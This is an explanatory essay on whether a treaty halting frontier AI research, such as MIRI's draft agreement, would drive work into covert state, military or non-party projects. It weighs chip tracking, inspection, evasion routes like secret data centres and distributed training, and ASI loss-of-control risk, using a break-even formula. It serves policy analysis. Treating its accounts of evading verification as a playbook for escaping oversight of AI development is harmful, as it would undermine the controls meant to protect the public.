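# Why an international treaty restricting frontier AI research might push work underground and lower safety

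## What a treaty would restrict and what going underground means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some researchers and politicians want an international treaty to halt or cap the research that advances these systems. They mainly fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual task and which people might be unable to control.

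Some critics of a treaty restricting frontier AI research accept that the research is dangerous but argue that the treaty would make the world less safe. They say the work would continue in secret state projects, exempt military laboratories or countries that never signed, where researchers would share less and take less care than companies working in the open. Because dangerous research also goes on without a treaty, these critics have to show that the research that survives one would be worse than the research it stops. Whether it would be depends first on what the treaty forbids.

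### What frontier AI development needs

Developers of frontier AI need chips, algorithms, data and skilled people. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model does well on enormous quantities of text and other data. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest runs use many thousands of specialised chips at once.

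Chips are the easiest of these inputs for governments to control because few firms can make them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines used to produce them.

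An algorithm, here meaning a method for designing or training a model, can spread through a paper or a conversation once somebody has thought of it. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year, and that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut it by a factor of 7.2.

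Data is hard to ration because much of it comes from the open internet. A treaty can at most require developers to show inspectors what they train on. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to frontier research, which is few enough that a government might be able to keep track of its own.

### The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues

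In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published what is probably the fullest draft treaty on the subject. MIRI is an American non-profit that regards catastrophe as the most likely result of building ASI with present methods. In the first of the draft's fifteen articles, each member state agrees not to develop ASI or permit activities that materially advance towards it.

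The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, so either could block a change. The staff of a Coalition Technical Body would handle the day-to-day work of keeping the definitions current, tracking chips and reviewing research. The aim is for all other states to join over time, because a narrower deal might not last long. By a rough estimate, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years if both countries stopped but policed nobody else.

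At the centre of the draft is a set of limits on training runs:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval necessary |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Ban |

These limits would cap new training well below the frontier of 2025, and even further below that of late 2026, although people could go on using old models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had by then trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with GPT-4. The Technical Body could grant exceptions for uses such as medical systems, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

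Limits on training would be hard to enforce unless inspectors could monitor the chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, states would have to place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility open to inspection. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Inside data centres, they would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared jobs to distinguish permitted use from forbidden training. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

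The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they take a little over seven days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who stays under the chip limit can therefore run small experiments unobserved but would find a prohibited run impractically slow.

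The most contentious article restricts research. It covers training methods that would markedly raise general capability or reduce the computing power it requires. It also covers more efficient AI chips and techniques for spreading a training run across scattered machines, since those would defeat inspection. The Technical Body would monitor and review some of this work, and members could not conduct, assist or permit the rest. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Each state would give a domestic agency the power to enforce the rules. Verification would rely on interviews with researchers, protected channels for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar techniques in the training runs they approve, because a new technique would be evidence of forbidden research.

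Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state that suspects another can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit like those the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows. The draft's Executive Council must approve these inspections by consensus, so the text appears to let either the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also commits both countries to independent checks by their own intelligence services.

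Enforcement begins with a demand for an explanation, which the accused state must answer within five days. If the Council confirms a violation, it can require extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, and it can call for sanctions. Members may also act against any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build ASI. These actions range from trade restrictions and visa bans to narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Members may use force only in an emergency or after everything else has failed, and they must explain the attack publicly and stop once the forbidden work stops.

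A state can leave on 12 months' notice, but during that year it must cooperate while the other states make sure it does not keep the capacity to pursue ASI. It is hard to see how they would get a departing great power to hand over its chips unless they threatened force. The halt has no fixed end. It would last until, among other conditions, researchers had years of recorded success in alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could take decades.

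Many of these mechanisms come from older arms control, and three institutions matter most for the dispute about secrecy. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear-armed states, and the other parties agree never to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons.

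The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its staff monitor more than 700 declared facilities with the help of over 1,400 surveillance cameras.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It has no inspectorate and no routine checks on compliance.

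Scher and colleagues say that such precedents show states can agree to similar rules, but that they do not guarantee the rules would work for AI.

### A pause, a compute cap and a research ban

A voluntary pause is much more limited than a treaty, because it binds only the company that makes it, and that company can drop it. In a current example reported in *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote at the end of November that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. A pause like this gives nobody a reason to hide, because nobody has broken a rule, but it does nothing to slow a rival.

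A cap on computing without a research ban lies between the two. Chips are easy to count and scientists could go on publishing, but Scher and colleagues reject this option because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty begins would need about 4 × 10²¹ after five years (10²⁴ divided by 3⁵). That is below the reporting threshold for training runs, and 16 H100s could do it in about three days. The authorities could keep lowering the cap, but they would eventually have to inspect home computers. A cap might slow algorithmic progress, because testing new methods also takes a good deal of computing, but the drafters can hardly count on that. A single invention on the scale of the transformer would use up two years of margin with little warning.

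Under a cap, the only thing violators would have to hide is a large training run, which needs a large building full of scarce chips. A research ban would also outlaw ideas and small experiments, which need hardly any equipment. Scher and colleagues add the research clause to close a real gap in the cap, but the clause also creates a new class of illegal work that is far easier to hide.

### Four things that "underground" can mean

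Warnings that AI research would go underground lump together at least four outcomes, which differ in whether the work is illegal and whom its sponsors are hiding it from.

A member state might sign the treaty and then run a covert project that violates it. Inspectors could not trust that state's sales records or count on its police, because the government responsible for enforcing the rules would be breaking them. Scher and colleagues concede that gathering chips into declared facilities may give too little assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search for undeclared ones. Wide membership does not prevent this, since each new member could cheat as well as help detect cheating by others. Whether a state is deterred depends on its chance of being caught and on the consequences.

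A company or small group that continues banned work against its own government's will has no state to protect it. The government can demand records from chip distributors, question the technicians who build data centres and send in the police. Wide membership does help here, because each additional member government has a duty to look for illegal work. It helps most against large firms, whose computing is the hardest to hide. A few skilled people with a dozen chips are harder to find. They could not do much with so few chips at present, but they could do more each year if algorithms kept improving despite the ban.

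Displacement means that researchers and investors move to a non-party, a state outside the treaty where the work is legal. This can happen openly, and a government might even advertise to attract AI companies. A treaty with wide membership could come closer to preventing displacement than any other outcome, because it would leave fewer places to go. The draft would also make those places less useful, because members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent computing from data centres in member states, under the same monitoring as everyone else. The protection has limits, as the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT show. It would be weakest against a non-party with its own chip industry, and since China already has the beginnings of one, a treaty without China would prevent very little.

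Work might also move to a military programme that the treaty exempts. This would be legal, and the programme could be as secret as any other weapons project. Universal membership would not help, because every member could claim the same exemption, so the treaty itself would have to rule it out. The draft by Scher and colleagues binds member states as well as the companies in their territory, and it contains no general exemption for armed forces. However, it leaves open giving foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that are sensitive for national security. States in a real negotiation would surely press for broader exceptions, as they did with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. That treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect, and the nuclear powers continued them.

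Scher and colleagues say their plan could fail if countries stay outside the agreement or if states inside it run covert projects. They add that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds ASI against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves. The critics have a similar worry, but Scher and colleagues still judge the unrestricted race to be more dangerous.

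Frontier AI research is already partly secret. Companies publish so little that confident estimates of training compute exist for only some of the notable models. The relevant loss from going underground is the move from this partial secrecy to the deeper secrecy of a project whose existence is a crime or a state secret.

### Where policy stands in December 2026

No treaty of this kind exists. The nearest thing to a first step is a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, announced in late September by the United States and China, the two governments whose signatures would matter most. They also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and their next exchange is due in or by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence".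 That is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so its use does not mean that the talks are about banning ASI.

Analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the United States and China to create a mechanism for notifying each other of accidents, but not comprehensive governance. Even this would require each government first to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments then to agree on which incidents count. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow.

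Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. It also cites China's state news agency, which reported Xi's call for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Such an understanding concerns how armed forces use AI but does not limit what they may train.

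MIRI's path to a treaty includes communication channels between senior officials as an early step. It also includes domestic tracking of AI hardware, advance notice of major training runs and joint tests of verification methods, none of which appear in the September statements.

The White House opposes anything stronger. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). At home, his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

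In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes its terms. The bill would bar developers from training or modifying any system at or above 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), with prison terms of up to 20 years for some reckless violations. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that the bill also calls for international agreements to stop others from building ASI abroad.

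Both versions of the bill remain in committee. Their prospects have improved somewhat because Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he means to revive the bill in January. But Congress cannot conclude a treaty by itself. The president negotiates treaties, two-thirds of the Senate must consent, and this president has said he will not allow such controls. A domestic pause could in principle come first, but without a treaty it would bind developers in the United States without stopping them from moving abroad.

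## The case that restriction makes AI less safe

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training AI systems stronger than GPT-4 for six months. The AI researcher Nora Belrose later made an early and full case against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She argued that a pause would confine safety researchers to models they could already control fairly well, and that AI might leap forward when it ended because hardware would have kept improving. She also argued that capability research would move underground and to countries with looser rules.

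Other critics have since added to the argument. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The prize is so large that somebody will carry on. Belrose expects every country to see enormous economic and military gains in refusing to sign a treaty, or in signing it and continuing in secret.
2. Those who carry on will be less cautious than those who stop. Belrose predicts that the least safety-conscious researchers would leave for countries without a pause, and that illegal laboratories would put much less emphasis on safety than legal ones.
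3. Hidden teams work without outside review, published safety results or whistleblowers. In *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a forum post about a proposed worldwide ban, the writer asks whether an underground laboratory would even hear of advances in safety research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects less transparency, and perhaps less competent alignment work, if a pause moves AI into the military.
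4. Lawful safety research slows down. Belrose says that researchers need strong models to test their ideas on, and that officials would have to check each safety project in case it also advanced capability.
5. The first dangerous system therefore comes from people who take less care than today's leading companies. The forum post's name for this is "change of the winner".

### Who would carry on

The argument assumes only that one capable actor will continue frontier research, so it is hard to reject at the outset. But a government's interest in continuing depends on how dangerous it believes the technology is. Joe Carlsmith illustrates this in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* with a race between two countries. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if neither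 hurries. If your rival is racing, you do better to race too. If your rival is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so you do better to hold back unless you value supremacy very highly.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt: each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. Many people assume that AI is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) contains a similar result, that a moratorium serves a state's own interest once the cost of losing control is high enough. The paper cites opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks from frontier AI, as signs that this point may be closer than people think. Polls and public declarations are weak evidence of what a government would do in secret. Carlsmith himself accepts that a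 leader who doesn't believe in the danger may race anyway, and Belrose doubts that anyone could persuade every government that alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe.

Belrose gives no data for her claim that the people who defy a pause would be careless. The claim is still plausible for private groups, because someone who breaks the law to build a dangerous machine probably worries less about the danger than someone who stops. It is less clear for states, because a government that takes the risk of an accident seriously might still start a covert project out of fear of its rival.

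According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), companies are also under pressure from competitors, shareholders and limited cash to release systems quickly, and they would not bear all of the harm they might cause. The paper concludes that a national or allied project may be safer, but the project it recommends would have several decision-makers sharing control of a single cluster. A covert project would not face pressure from shareholders, but it would probably have fewer people able to object. It would also have a reason to rush, since each extra month would bring another chance of discovery.

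### What hidden and lawful researchers would lose

An employee who warns outsiders about a danger in a covert project also reveals that the project exists, so its sponsor has a strong reason to silence the staff. By contrast, current and former employees of AI companies that operate openly were issuing dire public warnings about the technology in September 2026, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026).

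Hidden teams could still read whatever lawful researchers published, so how much safety knowledge they lost would depend on how far the treaty restricted publication. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* warns that a ban could be broad, because much safety research also helps to make AI more capable. A commenter on the post replies that secrecy would mostly be needed only for work on architectures, algorithms and hardware. He adds that scientists on military projects already have a large classified literature. A similar literature for AI would help lawful researchers with clearances, but a covert team in another country would still be unable to read it.

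Belrose worries that lawful safety research would lose feedback. Engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time, so they try something, see how it fails and correct it. If the law forbids models stronger than GPT-4, lawful researchers can't see how a safety method fails on a stronger one. Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence uses a similar idea. He assumes that safety progress is moderate until the crucial system exists, very rapid for weeks or months while researchers study it, fast for perhaps another year, and then slower. On these assumptions, a month of delay is worth most just after the system exists, so an early halt is a poor use of delay.

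Bostrom's phases are assumptions, and how much alignment researchers can learn from older models is an empirical question. Carlsmith makes the opposing point that safety work takes time and a race may not leave enough. He says that critics who accept that some futures are survivable only with a long delay are in effect planning to die in those futures.

### A pause in some countries or in all of them

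Much of the detail in Belrose's argument concerns a pause that only the United States and its allies adopt, as she acknowledges. She assumes that AI keeps improving in other countries, at a somewhat reduced pace. She predicts that illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries would train models on hardware abroad, that researchers would join companies based elsewhere, perhaps working remotely from home, and that foreign governments would court investment to get ahead. These predictions fit the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted much less well, because it controls chip sales and rented computing.

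Belrose has two other objections to a global pause. She thinks governments would refuse to join or would cheat. If a pause did hold, she fears that the global government needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe. She repeats in the comments under her essay that she would oppose a global pause even if it were achievable. The two objections are in tension, because stricter enforcement would make cheating harder but tyranny more likely. They are compatible only if any enforcement strict enough to catch cheats would also be too strict to tolerate. That may become true as training gets cheaper, because inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups with fewer chips.

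In American politics, the one-country version of the argument is still the most common. Opponents of a slowdown told NPR that it would let Chinese companies speed past American ones, and President Trump wrote that only China is happy about fears of rogue AI. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, accepts the worry about China but concludes that the two governments should negotiate a joint freeze.

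A formal model gives some support to the worry about one country holding back alone. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a leading country with a follower six months behind. At first the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower gains less from those ideas as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. But if the leader only slows down, the follower may catch up late in the race, when the systems are most dangerous. In Gan's calibration, capping the leader's monthly risk or delaying the use of new models in research lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the world's overall risk of one. These results depend on assumed numbers and concern restraint by one side. Gan finds that both sides gain when both stop, provided each can detect and answer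 a secret advance in time.

Even a one-country pause need not leave frontier research to reckless developers for long. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), a November reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, defends a version in which one company stops training first and resumes if others do not follow. Its staff would work on alignment and products in the meantime. Rivals that kept training would gain some ground, but only until the company resumed.

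### Military exemptions and covert signatories

Bostrom's 2026 paper lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Three of them concern displacement. Forbidden work could continue elsewhere, underground or with less scrupulous actors. A national security exemption could move AI from civilian laboratories into the armed forces. The parties to an international agreement could also cheat, or come into conflict after accusing one another of cheating. Bostrom calls these harms plausible but gives no probabilities, and he does not claim that they outweigh the benefits of a pause. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

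The military exemption is the most worrying of the three because states could use it without breaking the treaty. Closing the civilian laboratories would even help the exempt programme by freeing chips and skilled staff. Bostrom expects such a programme to put more emphasis on destructive uses and to face less democratic oversight. He also thinks it would increase the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. Inspectors could do little, since the treaty would give them no right to inspect the programme.

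Bostrom associates this danger mainly with bans that governments impose separately. An international ban that covered all new frontier systems and was effectively verified might avoid it. But he argues that without tight global enforcement, development would continue only in the least cooperative states and in secret programmes run by signatories. He also warns that tight enforcement might make the ban permanent, and that the enforcement system might lead towards global totalitarianism.

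Some critics argue from history that states would ignore a treaty. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an August 2026 essay in the Free Beacon, notes that four countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began. It argues that most American allies did not build their own because they trusted the United States to defend them, and that Washington cannot offer a comparable guarantee for AI. The essay ends by claiming that "unilateral disarmament does not work".

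The count of four means little without an estimate of how many countries would have built the bomb if there had been no treaty. Even if the NPT did fail, that would show only that determined states get round treaties, not that the treaty made their weapons programmes more dangerous, which is what opponents of restricting AI need to show. A treaty that binds both the United States and China would be unilateral disarmament only if China cheated and the United States did not.

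### The break-even point

A short calculation makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a forbidden project reaches dangerous AI while the treaty is in force.
- *h* is the chance of catastrophe if it does.
- *l* is the chance of catastrophe if no forbidden project gets there and the treaty comes to an orderly end, after which development resumes.
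- *o* is the chance of catastrophe without a treaty.

The treaty lowers the risk if

p·h + (1 − p)·l < o

The left-hand side adds up the two ways in which the treaty can end, each weighted by its probability. As long as *h* is larger than *l*, the condition can be rearranged to give the highest tolerable chance of a successful forbidden project:

p < (o − l) / (h − l)

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent with a hidden project, 5 per cent with an orderly restart and 10 per cent with the present race. The limit is then 0.05 divided by 0.25, or 20 per cent. The treaty makes the world safer if a hidden project's chance of success is below that limit, even though such a project would be three times as dangerous as the present race. The table shows how the limit changes.

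| Risk from a hidden project (*h*) | Risk after an orderly end (*l*) | Risk without a treaty (*o*) | Treaty lowers risk if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 5% | 10% | 9% |
| 15% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 1% | 10% | 31% |
| 30% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 5% | 20% | 60% |

The limit falls by more than half if the hidden project is twice as dangerous. It also falls by more than half if the treaty period achieves little and the eventual restart carries a risk of 8 per cent instead of 5. Critics who can show that the halt would achieve little can therefore make their case without saying much about secrecy.

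If an orderly restart after a pause would be at least as dangerous as the present race, and a hidden project more dangerous still, a treaty cannot lower the risk even if nobody cheats. The danger of a restart depends partly on hardware. Belrose expected chip performance per dollar to keep doubling every two and a half years, which would multiply it by 16 in ten years and by 256 in twenty. If a pause stopped only the training of new models, developers could use all of that improvement on the day the pause ended. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers hardware too, so less improvement would build up.

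The treaty lowers the risk, however much cheating there is, if a hidden project would be no more dangerous than the open race and an orderly restart would be safer. Critics therefore have to show that a secret project is considerably more dangerous than several companies racing in public.

The case that restriction makes AI less safe is easier to make for someone who thinks the public race is fairly safe. A hidden project could be up to ten times as dangerous as a public race with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, but at most twice as dangerous as one with a 50 per cent risk, because no probability exceeds 100 per cent. Suppose a hidden project would certainly cause a catastrophe if it succeeded, and an orderly restart carried a 5 per cent risk. If the public race carried a 50 per cent risk, the treaty would still lower the overall risk as long as the hidden project had less than a 47 per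 cent chance of success.

Other writers' illustrative figures also give high limits. Carlsmith's are 50 per cent for the country that builds first, 60 per cent for its rival and 10 per cent for mutual restraint. Used as *o*, *h* and *l*, they give a limit of 80 per cent. Gan uses a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed and 40 per cent under a strict safety regime. Used as *o* and *l*, these give a limit of 58 per cent even if a hidden project is certain to end in disaster. Gan's range for full speed runs from 25 to 75 per cent, and neither writer offers these numbers as forecasts. Still, they help to explain why people who expect disaster by default care so little about the underground objection. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* agrees up to a point that a change of winner matters much less to someone who is nearly certain of doom, but it addresses readers who put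 the chance between 10 and 90 per cent.

If the treaty exempts military research, *p* must also include the chance that a legal military programme succeeds, which might be close to 100 per cent for a well-funded programme over many years. In that case, the treaty lowers the risk only if the military programme would be safer than the companies it replaced.

### How the chance of a breakout changes

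A longer treaty gives hidden projects more time. If one has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding each year, its cumulative chance reaches 20 per cent during the twelfth year. Safety research in the meantime should make an orderly restart less dangerous, which raises the limit, but only up to a point. With *h* at 30 per cent and *o* at 10 per cent, the limit is 33 per cent even if the restart becomes perfectly safe, and at 2 per cent a year the cumulative chance reaches that after about twenty years. Scher and colleagues expect that their halt might have to last decades, so on these numbers it would need to keep the yearly chance well under 2 per cent.

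The yearly chance probably would not stay constant either. *The Closing Window* (2026), by MIRI's technical governance team, warns that the spread of hardware and better algorithms could make AI harder for governments to restrain. Gan adds that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a country that starts cheating reaches the old frontier sooner. In his example, it needs 12 months at the beginning of the pause but fewer than six after two years. The other country then has less time to notice and respond, so it must spend more on monitoring. After nearly 19 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to at least one of the two. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months. These limits depend on growth in computing power, however, and the main tool that advocates of a halt propose is control of the chip supply. Mint's *Pressing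 pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* argues that halting production of chips suitable for training could sustain a pause for a decade or more.

Enforcement also affects *p* and *h*. Stricter inspection should stop most would-be violators, but those who remain are likely to be the most determined and secretive. A commenter under *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* accepts that this selection is a real danger if ASI is easy to build. He thinks it more likely that ASI needs large resources, which a good ban would deny to hidden projects. He adds that secret projects are already possible under today's few controls, so *o* includes some of the danger that critics blame on a treaty. He concedes that a badly designed ban could leave fewer hidden projects but give the survivors a better chance of winning, because open competition would have stopped.

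### What the calculation omits

The treaty could collapse, but the inequality assumes that it ends either in an orderly way or with a successful forbidden project. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China slow development together and pause it from 2035 to 2040. One of its contributors writes in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that the deal breaking down is a bigger risk than covert projects.

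Suppose the illustration also includes a 20 per cent chance that the treaty collapses into a new race, and that this race carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe because it starts suddenly and with better hardware. If the other figures stay the same, collapse contributes 4 percentage points of risk, and the tolerable chance of a successful hidden project falls from 20 per cent to 8 per cent.

The comparison also leaves out the risk of war. Belrose expects countries that have paused to be tempted to attack those that have not, before the holdouts' research gets too far, and the draft treaty allows members to use force as a last resort. A war between nuclear powers could be a catastrophe even if nobody built ASI. The comparison should count the chance of such a war against the treaty, minus the chance that an unrestricted race would itself lead to war.

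A delay would also postpone the benefits of AI. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it arrives and doesn't kill them. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone is above about 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth roughly 40 years. His more detailed models often favour a delay of months or a few years. These results count only people alive now. Bostrom showed in earlier work that when future generations also count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

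The formula also leaves out who ends up with power. Smaller AI companies told NPR that a freeze would lock in the market leaders' advantage. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which has backing from the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best and fears that the gap would become permanent. Carlsmith, who is more concerned about political power, argues that international restraint tends to centralise AI development, especially if somebody has to decide which safety research may continue and when capability work may resume. It could also give authoritarian governments an advantage. If a dictatorship broke the treaty, built an ASI that obeyed the regime and used it to dominate everyone else, the result would count as a catastrophe in the formula only if *h* included domination as well as loss of control.

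## The case for a verified halt despite some cheating

Supporters of a halt accept that somebody may cheat, but they think a treaty could still make the world safer if the projects it misses stay too small and slow to build ASI before safety research catches up. In the break-even formula, they want to limit *p*, the chance that a forbidden project succeeds, and use the time to lower *l*, the risk when development resumes.

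Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies a halt despite its drawbacks. Governments already impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Scher and colleagues' draft sets no fixed end date because they think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

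### How a halt would shrink forbidden research

A ban would first cut off funding. Frontier companies pay for chips and staff by selling access to their models and by raising capital from investors who expect future sales, and a hidden project could do neither without attracting attention. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects investment in the banned fields to shrink as the legal and financial risks grow. A government could still fund a project from a secret budget, so the loss of revenue would mostly hurt companies and private groups.

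Criminal law would discourage individual researchers. The draft treaty requires only that each member prohibit and prevent restricted research, but Scher thinks the penalties could include prison and that the work would become strongly stigmatised. He guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its pre-treaty level. He calls this figure speculative, gives no calculation and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is.

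*Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more optimistic. It guesses that a ban on publishing better algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly every corporation. Police and intelligence agencies would pursue the rest as seriously as they would someone enriching uranium in a garage. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some people might form an underground network to share results, and that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private.

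Even if Scher's range is right, the effect of the remaining research depends heavily on who does it. Suppose that ten companies of equal size do all of today's frontier research, and that 10 per cent of it continues despite the halt. Hundreds of scattered enthusiasts doing that work would probably achieve little, but a government that concentrated it in one project would have the equivalent of a whole frontier company. If only 1 per cent continued, the government would have the equivalent of a tenth of a company. Criminal law would also do least to deter people working on their own government's orders.

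The small number of qualified researchers should make a ban easier to enforce. One supporter of a halt guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate. That would still be fast enough to undermine a treaty meant to last decades, so the ban would have to reach well beyond those 500.

The argument from scarce talent weakens as AI systems take over research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. A hidden project could then copy its researchers as software. It would need fewer recruits and have fewer potential whistleblowers, and prison would not deter the copies. Scher thinks closer monitoring could partly compensate, because inspectors could watch AI systems much more closely than people without raising the same legal and moral objections. But they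 could do so only on chips they knew about, and he considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can automate its own development, partly for this reason.

### Why isolation might be an advantage

Critics worry that hidden researchers would lose outside review and published safety results. Some supporters of a halt would welcome AI research going underground, because hidden teams would also lose access to one another's capability results. They describe research as a series of discoveries, each building on the last. If a team keeps a discovery secret, every other team has to make it independently instead of starting on the next problem from a published result.

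Secrecy could slow research substantially. Suppose ten equally able teams need to make the same ten discoveries in order. A team working alone takes a year on average to make each one, though the time varies with luck. If the teams share every result immediately, they make a discovery about every five weeks and finish all ten in about a year. If they share nothing, the average team needs ten years and the luckiest needs a little under six. Each secretive team could be more careless than an open one, but lawful safety researchers would have almost five more years to prepare.

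The example exaggerates the benefit in some ways. Frontier companies already keep many of their methods secret, so researchers today share only some of their work. A large state project would also share results among its own staff. If it employed half of the people in the example, isolation would slow it much less than it would slow a cell of five enthusiasts. Every hidden team would also start with everything published before the ban.

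Small teams can also make useful discoveries with little equipment, but a secret team with a dozen chips might have no way of telling a good method from several bad ones. Scher cites research by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that developers had worked out around half of the new methods behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. However, people in the industry report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones.

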